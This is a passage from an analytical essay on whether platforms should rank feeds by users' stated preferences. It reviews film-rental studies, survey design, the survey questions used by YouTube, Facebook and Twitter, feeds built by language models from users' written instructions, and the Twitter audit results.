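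Misreporting is an unlikely explanation, because anyone who chose *Schindler's List* merely to look cultured would have had to watch it. The choice could reflect aspiration, but it could also reflect a wish for variety. Read and colleagues also predicted, and found, that people choose a greater mixture when they choose several things together. Someone picking three films may want one of them to be serious. A user could likewise want one documentary in every ten videos, and a survey that asks her about each video separately gives her no way to express that.

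It is also debatable whether choosing the lowbrow film is a lapse. Read and colleagues define a vice as something with a small reward now and a large cost later. In *More on Netflix*, Farrell (2004) published an email from a reader, Hunt Stilwell, who doubted that films fit this definition. Apart from perhaps some wasted time, watching *The Mask* has no obvious later cost that watching *Schindler's List* avoids. The pattern of choices could be real even if the moral labels are wrong.

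Stronger evidence comes from asking the same people twice. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, the office workers who had chosen a snack a week ahead got an unannounced chance to choose again when it arrived. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a review of research on how people weigh the present against the future, gives the results. The share picking something unhealthy rose from 26% to 70% among workers who chose just after lunch on both days, and from 78% to 92% among those who chose in the late afternoon on both days. A change in hunger can't easily explain the first increase, since the after-lunch group had recently eaten both times.

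The workers may have overvalued immediate pleasure when the snack arrived. But Ericson and Laibson point out that people can switch choices like this without changing their preferences. A worker might prefer an apple if nobody will offer her chocolate, but prefer chocolate if it will be on the tray, because resisting it is unpleasant. Asked a week ahead, she picks the apple, believing that the choice is final and she won't have to resist chocolate.

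A survey answer may depend on a similar assumption. A user who asks for documentaries may be imagining a feed without outrage clips. If the platform ranks a documentary first and leaves the clips right below it, it has followed her answer but hasn't given her the feed she imagined.

Read and colleagues ended by asking whether choices made in advance or choices made at the time are closer to what people "really" want. Their experiments didn't settle this, so a platform that favours advance choices has to justify doing so on other grounds.

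### What late DVDs prove

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among paying customers. Quickflix, an Australian company, posted DVDs to subscribers in the order of a list each subscriber kept. On its most popular plan, customers could hold three films at a time for as long as they liked without a late fee. Milkman and colleagues obtained four months of records from 2006, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals.

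Milkman and colleagues first placed each film on a scale from *want* (mainly short-term enjoyment) to *should* (mainly long-term benefit). A group of 145 American volunteers had rated a set of films that included 500 in the Quickflix catalogue. The researchers used those ratings to estimate scores for all 17,258 films from characteristics such as genre and age. A violent science-fiction horror film scored at the want end, and *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, at the should end.

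Customers kept "should" films longer. Films with a "should" score one standard deviation higher stayed at home about 2% longer on average, and the average rental lasted 12 days. The same customer would be expected to keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

Milkman and colleagues also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that customers had ranked in one order and could have returned in the other. Customers reversed the order in 13.3% of pairs when the film they had ranked higher was more of a should film, and in 11.3% when it was more of a want film. The researchers then analysed each customer separately and found that about 55% kept should films longer than want films.

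These differences are small. Customers usually returned films in the order they had requested them, even when the more serious film came first. This pattern somewhat overstates how closely people followed their plans, because in some pairs the second film must have arrived after the customer had watched the first. Still, if requests for serious films were mostly pretence, we would expect far more reversals.

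Customers might have kept should films longer because they liked them more and wanted to rewatch or lend them. Milkman and colleagues think this unlikely because should films were less popular, and allowing for popularity barely changed the result. Customers might also have kept a serious film on hand for the rare evening when they felt like watching it. Milkman and colleagues argue that customers would have had no reason to unlearn such a sensible habit, yet the delay shrank with experience. The effect was about 38% smaller for a customer whose number of past rentals was one standard deviation above average.

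People can also get better at a sensible habit, which weakens this argument. One commenter on Farrell's post said she arranged her Netflix list so that she never had more than one "virtue" film at home. A customer who learned to do this would have fewer serious films waiting for the right mood, so her delays would shrink even though waiting had been reasonable all along.

Milkman and colleagues also surveyed 121 people who had rented DVDs and returned a want film before a should film that they had rented first. Of these, 64.5% said the want film was more appealing at the time, 31.4% said they were saving the should film for the right mood, and 4.1% said they had kept the should film longer because they liked it so much. The most common answer supports the idea that people chose the film with more immediate appeal, but the nearly one-third who were waiting for the right mood may have been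 planning well.

The return dates don't show when customers watched a film, whether they watched it at all, or whether they were glad to have rented it. The scores reflect other people's opinions, whereas an enthusiast for military history might rent *Kokoda Frontline* as a treat. As customers gained experience, they did not rent fewer should films and may have rented slightly more, although that trend was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that they still endorsed their earlier requests after seeing how long the films sat on the shelf.

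### Netflix drops the stars

In April 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star rating scale with a thumbs up and a thumbs down. The company had 94 million subscribers and, as Liedtke (2017) reported, wanted more feedback from them. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that when Netflix tested the thumbs on hundreds of thousands of users in 2016, it received three times as many ratings. An executive quoted in BrainStation's *Netflix Officially Replaces Five-Star Rating System With Thumbs Up or Down* called the new system simpler and more intuitive.

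Netflix also had doubts about what its star ratings measured. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings In Favor Of Thumbs Up* (2017) reports that Todd Yellin, its vice-president of product, saw a large gap between how people rated things and what they watched. In his example, a viewer gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film.

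The viewer in this example may be truthful, though people often cite it as proof that viewers lie in surveys. She may think the documentary is the better film and still want the comedy most evenings. Star ratings prompt viewers to judge quality, but Netflix was using them to predict what she would like to watch.

The change may have reduced selection, since a platform that hears from more people has to guess about fewer. But having more ratings doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, and the thumbs also discard information. If the viewer likes both films, each now gets a thumbs up, and Netflix can no longer tell from her ratings that she thinks more highly of the documentary. It would have to distinguish the films using other evidence, mostly her viewing. The new scale therefore hides the part of the conflict between her judgement and her behaviour that a supporter of endorsement would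 most want to know about.

### Remembering, predicting and planning

People are poor at reporting even plain facts about their media use. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that had both people's own estimates and device records. The two correlated at about 0.38, so the estimates accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in recorded use. Self-reports of problematic use correlated even more weakly with the records.

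A platform can get the time someone spent on it from its own logs, so the finding matters more for questions that depend on the user's memory of that time. A user who says her evening viewing is excessive may be picturing three hours when it was one. Her complaint could then be mistaken even if she is clear about how much viewing is too much. Showing her the true figure before asking would remove that error. But the finding doesn't imply that she is equally bad at saying whether she liked the video that just ended, which hardly depends on memory.

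People's predictions about themselves also tend to be too flattering. In a study that Ericson and Laibson describe, people went to the gym one or two times a week less than they had predicted. In another, 68 of every 100 workers said they were saving too little for retirement. Of those 68, 24 planned to save more within two months, and three of the 24 had done so after four months. Some may have forgotten, which would not make their dissatisfaction any less genuine. Almost none of that dissatisfaction would have been visible in a record of their contributions.

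An experiment on exam preparation separates aspiration from misprediction. Students said when it would be ideal to start revising for a final exam and when they expected to start. On average, they expected to start about two and a half days after the ideal date, and they actually started about two days later than that. They had therefore foreseen more than half of the gap of around four and a half days between ideal and behaviour. The other two days were misprediction, which might reflect overconfidence about their free time as well as weak self-control.

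A platform could copy this design by asking a user how much news she would like in her feed and how much of it she expects to read. If she would like ten items a day, expects to read four and reads three, she has an aspiration she knows she won't fully meet, and her forecast is nearly right. If she expects to read all ten but reads three, her forecast is wrong, and the platform could tell her so before asking again what she wants.

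### Feeds curated for somebody else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to avoid social-desirability bias by asking people to design a feed for an imaginary user. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 20 of them in depth.

Participants first spent one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and were told to react instinctively. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues classified part of the content by scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets from 0 to 100. They counted untrustworthy outlets (those scoring below 60) as low quality, along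 with conspiracy and strongly partisan sources. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not engage with them significantly more.

The selection of participants partly guarantees this result. Kim and colleagues kept only people who had engaged with a type of low-quality post and given that type one coin or none, in either order. They excluded four people who showed no such gap between engagement and coins, because they wanted to study how people explain the gap rather than whether it exists, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

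Its counts imply that about 34 of the 38 people who reached this test passed it, but the test was easy to pass. Ten coins over eight posts average 1.25 each, so one coin is close to an even share, and a single reaction to the wrong post was enough to pass. The two tasks also differed in more than sincerity, since one rewarded speed, the other required trade-offs, and they did not use the same posts.

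In the interviews, each participant chose one of three personas: a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a 21-year-old conservative. The participant described the values that should guide this person's feed, then ranked 15 posts and removed unsuitable ones. Accuracy and trustworthiness came up in 11 of the 20 interviews, educational value in nine, relevance in seven and entertainment in five. Many participants also wanted a balance of political views. One placed Fox News next to CNN so that the persona would see more than one side.

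Kim and colleagues then showed participants the same posts ranked by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more reliable sources near the top. Most participants were more satisfied with their own feeds. However, the engagement ranking reflected the reactions of Facebook users in general, not those of the participant or the persona, so the comparison shows how participants' ideals differ from other people's behaviour. Participants had also just spent part of an hour building their own feeds when they judged them, and nobody used either feed for an evening.

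Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two of them deliberately thought like a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up favouring posts that grabbed attention. So someone can state her values accurately and still rate individual posts in ways that work against them. A platform that ranked by her ratings would repeat her mistakes about sources, while one that asked about her values could apply them with better information.

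The persona probably makes participants less tempted to misrepresent themselves, since nobody has to admit to liking gossip. But they were thinking aloud to a researcher on a recorded video call, so they still had a motive to come across well, in this case as responsible curators.

A more serious problem is that the persona changes the question to what is good for someone else. One participant left out darker topics because the persona didn't "need to deal with something like this". Another wanted the persona to see opposing views so as not to assume that their own side could do no wrong. People may prescribe a more wholesome feed for others than they would endorse for themselves, even after careful thought. Kim and colleagues explain that the task was meant to bring out judgements about what should guide feeds in general, not participants' personal preferences.

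The coin allocations are better evidence of personal endorsement because participants were describing their own ideal feed, and there too they favoured quality. That agreement is encouraging, but both results could come from a wish to look responsible. A direct test would ask people to build one feed for themselves and one for a persona with a similar background, with half of them working in private. If privacy changed people's own feeds much more than the persona's, asking about a persona would be removing bias. If the persona's feed was still more earnest than the feeds people built for themselves in private, people would be prescribing what others should see.

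### What better questions can repair

Designers can improve survey answers in several ways, each of which addresses different faults. In the table, "thin aspiration" means an aspiration that the user would drop once she considered what she would have to give up for it. An aspiration she would still hold after considering this needs no remedy.

| Remedy | Misreporting | Thin aspiration | Misprediction | Selection |
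|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about an item just seen | Remains | Reduced | Mostly removed | Remains |
| Ask again later about regret | Remains | Reduced | Mostly removed | May get worse |
| Let people answer anonymously | Mostly removed | Remains | Remains | Slightly reduced |
| Attach a cost to the choice | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Remains | May get worse |

A user asked about a video she has just finished doesn't have to predict her reaction to it. She also judges a particular documentary, which may have been dull, rather than the appealing category of documentaries. Using her answer to decide what she wants next week still requires a prediction. Such questions can't reveal a wish for something that never appears in her feed, or a wish about the feed as a whole, such as the political balance that Kim and colleagues' participants wanted.

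A survey sent the next day can detect regret that users did not yet feel while watching, but only among those who return to the app and are willing to answer. If the users who most regret their evenings on the app delete it, the average regret among respondents will fall. Users may also say they regret watching a video because that seems the respectable answer, so a platform should also ask whether they would have regretted missing it.

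Anonymity helps against embarrassment but leaves sincere answers as they are. It also has a cost for ranking, since a platform can't adjust a person's feed to an answer it can't connect to her. It can still use anonymous answers to measure how far ordinary ones are off. In a technique called *randomised response*, each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she says yes whatever the truth is. A yes therefore gives nobody away. If *p* is the true share who enjoy gossip videos, the expected share of yes answers is

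0.5 + 0.5*p*

If 70% say yes, *p* is 40%. If only 25% had said yes when the app asked directly, the 15-point difference would be an estimate of misreporting. The platform could then correct the average for gossip by that much without learning any one user's tastes.

Choices that require people to give something up test whether they mean what they say. A user might pay money for a different algorithm, or give up something else, as with Kim and colleagues' ten coins. The coins force only a weak trade-off, because participants didn't have to live with the feed they spent them on. A limit on clips that a user can't lift until the weekend is a stronger test. Refusing the limit doesn't prove that her wish to watch fewer clips is weak, since she may want to keep her evenings flexible.

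Paying also doesn't make people better at predicting their own behaviour. Ericson and Laibson describe gym members who chose a flat monthly fee that worked out at $17 per expected visit, when they could have paid $10 a visit. Many had presumably counted on going more often. They were sincere enough to spend money, but a platform that treated the purchase as proof of what they would later be glad of would have repeated their mistake.

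None of these remedies does much about selection, and some make it worse by demanding more of respondents. A platform could choose a small random sample of users and pay them enough that nearly all of them answer, including people who normally dismiss surveys. Their answers would show how far the usual respondents differ from everyone else. Kim and colleagues' participants, for example, had all agreed to take paid surveys, record themselves on video and spend an hour discussing news feeds. People who would do that may well care more about the quality of their news than people who wouldn't.

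## Who writes the survey questions

Even when a representative group of users answers honestly and after some thought, the platform learns only their answers to the questions it asked. The woman who watches outrage clips might say that one of them wasted her time, that everything in it was true, and that more people ought to see it. Each answer could be her considered view, and the platform would treat the clip differently depending on which question it asked. The fourth premise therefore depends on who chooses the question as well as on how well people answer it.

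### Three kinds of question

A platform can ask about the user (was this post worth your time?), the item (is it accurate?) or society (is it good for the world?). Suppose three posts compete for the top of a feed in a small town: a video of teenagers fighting outside the local school, the council's budget summary, and an invented story about a dog that rescued a child. The numbers are made-up probabilities that one parent in the town would answer yes to each question.

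| Post | Worth your time? | Accurate? | Good for the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School fight | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Council budget | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dog story | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The video of the fight ranks first if the platform uses the parent's answers about what is worth her time, second if it uses her answers about accuracy, and last if it uses her answers about what is good for the world. Her answers are consistent with one another. She wants to know what happened outside her son's school, suspects that someone cut the video to hide how the fight started, and thinks strangers shouldn't be passing it around.

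A platform that combines the questions still has to choose how much each one counts. If it adds the three probabilities, the budget ranks first with 1.9, followed by the fight with 1.7 and the dog with 1.4. If it counts "worth your time" twice, the fight ranks first with 2.5 and the budget has 2.2.

The parent is the best authority on whether a post was worth her time. She may not know whether the council's figures are right, and an auditor would be better to ask. When she says whether the video is good for the world, she is giving an opinion about its effects on other people, and her neighbours may disagree. The argument that a person's considered judgments represent what she wants is about her own life, so it supports asking what was worth her time much more directly than asking what is true or good for everyone.

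### YouTube's stars and its evaluators

YouTube asks some viewers to give a video they watched one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos they give four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It also asks them for reasons, for example whether a highly rated video was inspirational or meaningful.

YouTube's choice of a four-star cut-off can affect which of two videos does better, even when viewers' opinions stay the same. Suppose every viewer of one ten-minute video gives it three stars, while half the viewers of another ten-minute video give it five and half give it one. Both average three stars. With the cut-off at four, the first video earns no valued watchtime and the second earns an average of five minutes per viewer. With the cut-off at three, the first would earn ten minutes per viewer and the second would still earn five.

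YouTube chose the wording and the scale too. Some viewers answer the survey, and a model predicts how everyone else would answer. The company holds back some answers from training to test the model, which shows how well it predicts star ratings but not whether they are the right thing to predict. YouTube doesn't state how much the survey counts, and says that its system follows no set formula. For instance, if someone shares even the videos she rates one or two stars, the system gives her shares less weight.

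For news and information, YouTube also has trained evaluators answer a different set of questions. Following published guidelines, they judge such things as the speaker's reputation and whether a video is inaccurate, intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube uses a model to extend their judgements to the rest of the site, then demotes any video it classes as "borderline", meaning close to breaking its rules. It points out that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it doesn't want to recommend them, and it says that its responsibility to society can overrule viewers' satisfaction.

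When the few viewers who find borderline videos satisfying rate them highly, YouTube follows its evaluators instead. This is reasonable for videos claiming that the Earth is flat, since a viewer's satisfaction isn't evidence that the claim is true. But YouTube also defends the policy by citing surveys in which most viewers said they did not want borderline videos recommended. It can't justify overriding the viewers who like these videos by saying that users asked for it.

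### What Facebook asked

Facebook has used a wider range of questions. TechRadar's *Here's how Facebook will make your News Feed more 'informative'* describes an early programme in which panel members rated stories from "really not informative" to "really informative". Facebook's *News Feed FYI* describes another signal, the probability that a user would want to see a story at the top of her feed.

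In 2019, Facebook began asking users whether posts were worth their time. Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019), in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, announced that the company would rank links by how worthwhile it predicted each user would find them. It extended this ranking to photos and videos that August. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, gave the question's exact wording, "Is this post worth your time?", and announced tests of further questions.

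| What Facebook asked about | Who answered | What it did with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| How informative a story is | Members of its Feed Quality Program | Made one ranking signal among many |
| Which friends a user is closest to | Users it surveyed | Predicted whose posts each user would want to see |
| Whether a post is worth the user's time | Users it surveyed | Moved similar posts up or down |
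| Whether a post is inspirational | Users in a series of global tests | Planned to show more such posts near the top |
| Whether to show more or fewer posts on a topic, such as cooking or politics | Users it surveyed | Planned to adjust topics by people's collective answers |

Facebook chose the questions in every row, and these announcements give no weights. Gupta says only that engagement would remain one of many signals.

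The question about inspiration shows how much the choice of question can matter. Facebook chose it because people had said they wanted more uplifting posts. But a user might find a blunt article about her pension well worth her time without finding it inspirational, and a ranking that rewards inspiration would put a photograph of a national park above it. Gupta also describes a plan to look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they would like to see less of. Someone who values angry posts about a corrupt mayor could say so only if the survey also asked what to keep.

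### Posts that users called bad for the world

The best-documented case of a survey question about society is a Facebook experiment called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported it in the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, based partly on an internal summary of the results. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees.

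Facebook engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then demoted those posts in a test. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The internal summary called the results good except for the "decrease in sessions, which motivated us to try a different approach". The team then tested a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly, which Facebook approved. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds than in the first test, but neither visits nor time spent fell.

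The strength of a demotion, like the weight on a survey term, can decide whether a post keeps its place even when users' answers stay the same. At Facebook, users said which posts were bad for the world, and staff who were watching the number of visits decided how much those answers would count.

A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed its feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who had talked to the newspaper had no power to make decisions. The first claim is compatible with the internal summary, because the team may also have had other reasons. Roose and colleagues don't give the size of the fall in visits.

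The fall in visits is hard to interpret. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the forward-looking side of the user decides whether to open the app, so fewer visits would suggest that the feed had become less worth visiting. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, impulse also brings people back for a short time, so fewer visits could mean that the feed had become less tempting. Facebook could have learned more by asking people in the test whether their feeds were still worth their time. If they had said no, the experiment would have shown a real conflict between what users want for themselves and what they think is good for everyone. A platform might still choose the second because some posts harm other people, but that is a different justification from serving the user.

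The wording "bad for the world" is also ambiguous. A person who applies it to an accurate report of a massacre may be thinking of the massacre rather than the report. A model trained on such answers could demote serious news along with cruel posts. YouTube says watchtime rose 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid content, though it used evaluators rather than a survey to find unwanted videos. Demotion therefore doesn't always reduce engagement, and the effect probably depends on which posts the survey question identifies.

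### Picking an anchor

A designer who uses data to determine what counts as value still has to make some of these choices. The method in Milli, Belli and Hardt's *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) comes as close as any to avoiding them, since the designer only has to assume how one signal, the *anchor*, relates to value. Working with Twitter's data, they chose "See less often", a button that users can tap on a notification about a tweet. They assumed that nobody who taps it values that notification, and then worked out what other behaviour implies from how often it goes together with a tap.

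Suppose, for example, that users value half of their notifications and tap the button on 2% of the rest, or 1% of all notifications. If they tap it on only 0.2% of the notifications whose tweets they repost, then about a tenth of those notifications were unwanted (0.2% divided by 2%), and users valued the other 90%.

This works only if reposting doesn't change how likely someone is to tap the button on an unwanted notification. Opening a notification does change it, because people often have to look at a tweet before they know that they don't want it. If users tap the button on 1.5% of the notifications they open, the same arithmetic implies that 75% of those notifications were unwanted. But if opening raises the chance of a tap on an unwanted notification from 2% to 4%, only 37.5% were unwanted, and opening becomes a sign that the user wanted the notification.

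Milli and colleagues encountered this problem. They gave each notification an initial 0.5 chance of being valued, and their model revised that figure based on what the user did. They ran the model on three days of data, with and without a direct link from clicking or opening a notification to tapping the button.

| What the user did | Probability of value without the link | Probability of value with the link |
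|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingered for more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

Without the link, watching the video counts against a tweet. The designers preferred the model with the link because users did tap the button more often after clicking or opening, and because its results fitted their own sensible expectation that such behaviour should be a good sign. They also had to assume what share of the notifications users valued. They chose none for those Twitter had sent at random and half for those its algorithm had selected, and warned that this was a rough shortcut.

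The figure for lingering deserves some suspicion. It makes a twelve-second pause slightly better evidence of value than a reply, but Brown listed six explanations for such a pause, including his spouse talking to him. The figure may be right on average for people who have already opened a tweet. Milli and colleagues suggest comparing the inferred value with survey answers, but they evaluated only whether the pattern of results makes sense.

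They acknowledge that the designer can give value "subtly different meanings" by choosing the anchor and the links. They considered the "Favorite" button a doubtful anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" is a better choice, but it concerns what a user wants to receive. If the designer instead anchored the model to answers about what is bad for the world, an angry reply might count against a tweet that the user was glad to have seen. Critics can argue about one stated assumption more easily than about twenty weights, but they still need another way to decide which anchor is right.

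### What people think should spread

In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues asked 511 people, who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, what goes viral on social media and what should. Participants thought divisive posts, moral outrage, negative content and misinformation were likely to go viral but should not. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but probably wouldn't. Their answers varied little with their political views or use of social media.

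Such agreement is rare, and it suggests that a platform promoting outrage could not claim to be giving the public what it asks for. Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, similarly argue that widely shared content is often not widely liked. But people may agree about labels more than about posts. Hardly anyone will say that misinformation should spread, but people can still disagree about whether a particular claim about vaccines or an election is false. Someone may also see outrage from her own side as necessary criticism.

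The question also concerns what everyone should see. The parent could say that videos of school fights should not go viral and still want the one from her son's school in her own feed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) instead asked Twitter users about tweets from their own timelines. They found that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm amplified hostile, emotional content compared with a chronological feed. Users still slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall but were less likely to prefer its political ones, according to a summary two of the researchers wrote for CloudResearch, a company that recruits study participants.

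A user can therefore disapprove of what an algorithm spreads and still like much of what it selects for her. The two surveys had different participants, and one asked about general categories while the other asked about specific tweets, so we can't tell how many people hold both views. A platform could find out by asking the same users both questions about the same posts.

### A meeting about cat videos

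Designers can gradually replace users' wishes with their own, though they seldom set out to. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can happen through an invented dialogue at a company called Gamaface, whose software suggests what three billion people should do next. The chief executive wants to measure whether those people are getting what they really want.

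Randy, a libertarian, sees nothing wrong with ranking by behaviour. He thinks that if people keep watching cat videos, the company should show them more. When colleagues object that people might be addicted, he adds a survey that occasionally asks users to what extent they are doing what they most want to do, given their options.

Harald, a user researcher, answers that people often regret what they wanted at the time. He would have each user rate how well her past activities match what her ideal self would do.

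Nichola, the ethicist, also doubts that regret is a reliable guide, because someone might have regretted a different life even more. She proposes guiding young users by the choices and regrets of similar people with more life experience. She also suggests relying on experts: psychologists would identify what makes nearly everyone miserable, and each user would pick a philosophy or religion to supply the rest of the guidance.

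Randy starts by ranking on what a user does, but by the end of the meeting, a twenty-year-old's feed may depend on what sixty-year-olds regret. Each proposal fixes a real fault in the previous one, and nobody suggests ignoring the user. The chief executive, who has insisted that Gamaface must have no ethical bias because its algorithms are "just based on pure mathematics and user behaviour", adjourns for lunch without making a decision.

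YouTube similarly moved from clicks to viewing time, then to star ratings, and for some subjects to evaluators, with a good reason at each step. Lyngs and colleagues mention a much older case from the 1960s, when the programmer Warren Teitelman designed software to correct users' typing errors by guessing what they had meant. He called the idea "Do What I Mean", and critics said the software did what Teitelman would have meant.

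Lyngs and colleagues conclude that every measure assumes something about what a good life is, and that few arguments decisively favour one measure over the rest. They do, however, consider treating clicks or time spent as true preference clearly worse than several alternatives. They would let users choose between Randy's, Harald's and Nichola's ways of inferring what they want. Someone would still have to decide which options to offer and which one to use for people who never choose.

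### Letting users write their own instructions

Language models let users describe the feed they want in their own words. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared such descriptions with the usual method of predicting a person's tastes from the behaviour of similar people. Predictions from text were much better when the system knew little of a person's history, and remained competitive as it learned more. The best predictions combined the text, the behavioural data and a table of features that a language model had extracted from the text. Free text therefore carries information about people's tastes, though predicting someone's tastes accurately does not guarantee a feed she would endorse.

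The main difficulty is that people leave out their priorities. The parent might write that she wants local news and nothing cruel. The video of the school fight is both local and cruel, and her instructions don't settle what to do with it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a study in which an automated interview drew out preferences that people had not written down. Participants approved nearly all the additions but did not prefer the resulting feeds. Most descriptions did not rank one wish above another, so a short description with a few clear wishes could produce a better feed than a long one. The researchers have since added a step in which users rank their preferences.

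Asking more questions can help, but it can also call for opinions that a person doesn't have. In a conversation in *Beyond expert users* (2026), a film-finding assistant asks how strictly to interpret "strong adult female lead" and whether a British-American co-production would do. The paper argues that such assistants should help people construct their preferences instead of only drawing them out. That fits the evidence that people often form preferences while answering. This approach also gives influence to whoever designs the assistant, because the options it offers will affect what the user ends up wanting.

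Designers also make choices that users may not notice. *Bonsai* (2025) builds feeds from written preferences, but its designers tell the language model that the user wants a diverse feed with content beyond her specific preferences. This instruction applies even to users who don't want that. *PILOT* (2025) is more transparent, since it lets users write rules and records why it showed or hid each post. But in one study, its designers limited each feed to five sources and 2,000 posts, so users controlled the order only within that pool.

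Some researchers ask about values instead of posts. Stanford (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and compared their answers with the content of their feeds. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein concludes that people's values should inform platforms as much as engagement does. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests two ways of ranking by values, one based on a survey of the user's own values and one with a slider for each value in the feed. The paper acknowledges that the values people hold may differ from the values they want to see in their feeds; a humble person, for example, may not want to read about humility.

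### Deciding together, or at least in the open

Individual instructions can't settle whether the video of the fight should spread through the town, because that affects the teenagers in it and everyone who knows them. A platform could put such decisions to public deliberation. It might invite a random sample of users to spend several weekends hearing from teachers, reporters and teenagers, and then let them choose a survey question and decide how much it should count. They would consider trade-offs that someone answering a survey doesn't see. But the panel's authority over people who didn't take part would be hard to justify. A panel from one country has little claim to decide for users in another, and a majority on a worldwide panel could impose its politics on minorities everywhere. The agreement that Rathje and colleagues found would also probably shrink once a panel had to define "divisive".

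Outside researchers can ask questions that a company has little reason to ask. Northwestern (2026) reports an experiment in which people who used an engagement-based feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. A survey about whether each post was worth their time would not have revealed that mistake. But the researchers had to build their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller social network, because outsiders don't control the ranking on large platforms and can't make a platform adopt their findings. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, which describes another experiment with alternative feeds, notes that platforms may hesitate to use algorithms that threaten their business, and that regulation may be necessary.

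The least demanding reform would be for platforms to publish their questions and weights. They already publish parts of this, such as Facebook's "worth your time" wording and the guidelines for YouTube's evaluators. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists some of the system's main predictions, including whether a user will scroll past a post, and the signals behind each, but it gives no weights.

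Publishing the weights would be of limited help. A weight's size doesn't show how many posts it moves, and on YouTube a signal's importance varies by user. Weights can also change quickly. Roose and colleagues report that a few days after the 2020 American election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's secret quality scores for news publishers, which normally played a minor part, and that the company later called the change temporary.

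A platform would reveal more by publishing how its ranking changes when it leaves the survey out, such as how many of the top ten posts in a typical feed would differ. An outsider who knew only that Facebook had asked users what was bad for the world could not have told whether it was using the strong demotion or the weaker one that replaced it.

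## What happens when a feed is ranked by stated preferences

The fifth premise is that if a platform chooses a sensible survey question and its users answer carefully, ranking by their answers leaves them better off. Researchers have tested parts of this with real tweets, news articles and Facebook posts, but they have defined "better off" differently each time. The woman who watches outrage clips might get more of what she asks for but enjoy her evenings less. She might also feel that her time was well spent but open the app less often.

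### Twitter's picks and the newest tweets

The most detailed test is the audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension hid each user's engagement-based timeline while it copied the first ten tweets. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. Some took part up to four times, so the study collected 1,730 pairs of timelines.

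The newest tweets make a useful comparison because they come from accounts the user chose to follow. Someone who follows a lot of angry commentators will find anger in both lists, so a difference between the lists suggests that the algorithm caused it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the algorithm has also influenced whom people follow over the years.

For each tweet, users said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, the engagement-based timeline averaged 0.53 and the newest tweets averaged 0.51. The difference is 0.06 standard deviations of users' average scores, equivalent to one tweet in fifty moving from "indifferent" to "yes". For political tweets, the engagement-based timeline scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest tweets, equivalent to roughly one political tweet in fifteen moving down one step,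 such as from "yes" to "indifferent".

The content of the two timelines differed more than the ratings did. Authors in the engagement-based timeline came across as angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and as more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. Readers felt angrier and happier after reading these tweets, and thought worse of their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had predicted the rise in happiness but had expected anger to fall.

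Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. Milli and colleagues conclude that this timeline serves revealed preferences better than stated ones, especially on politics. But overall, users said they wanted its tweets slightly more than those in a chronological feed, so a platform that discarded engagement signals and showed the newest tweets would not satisfy stated preferences any better.

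### The same tweets in a different order

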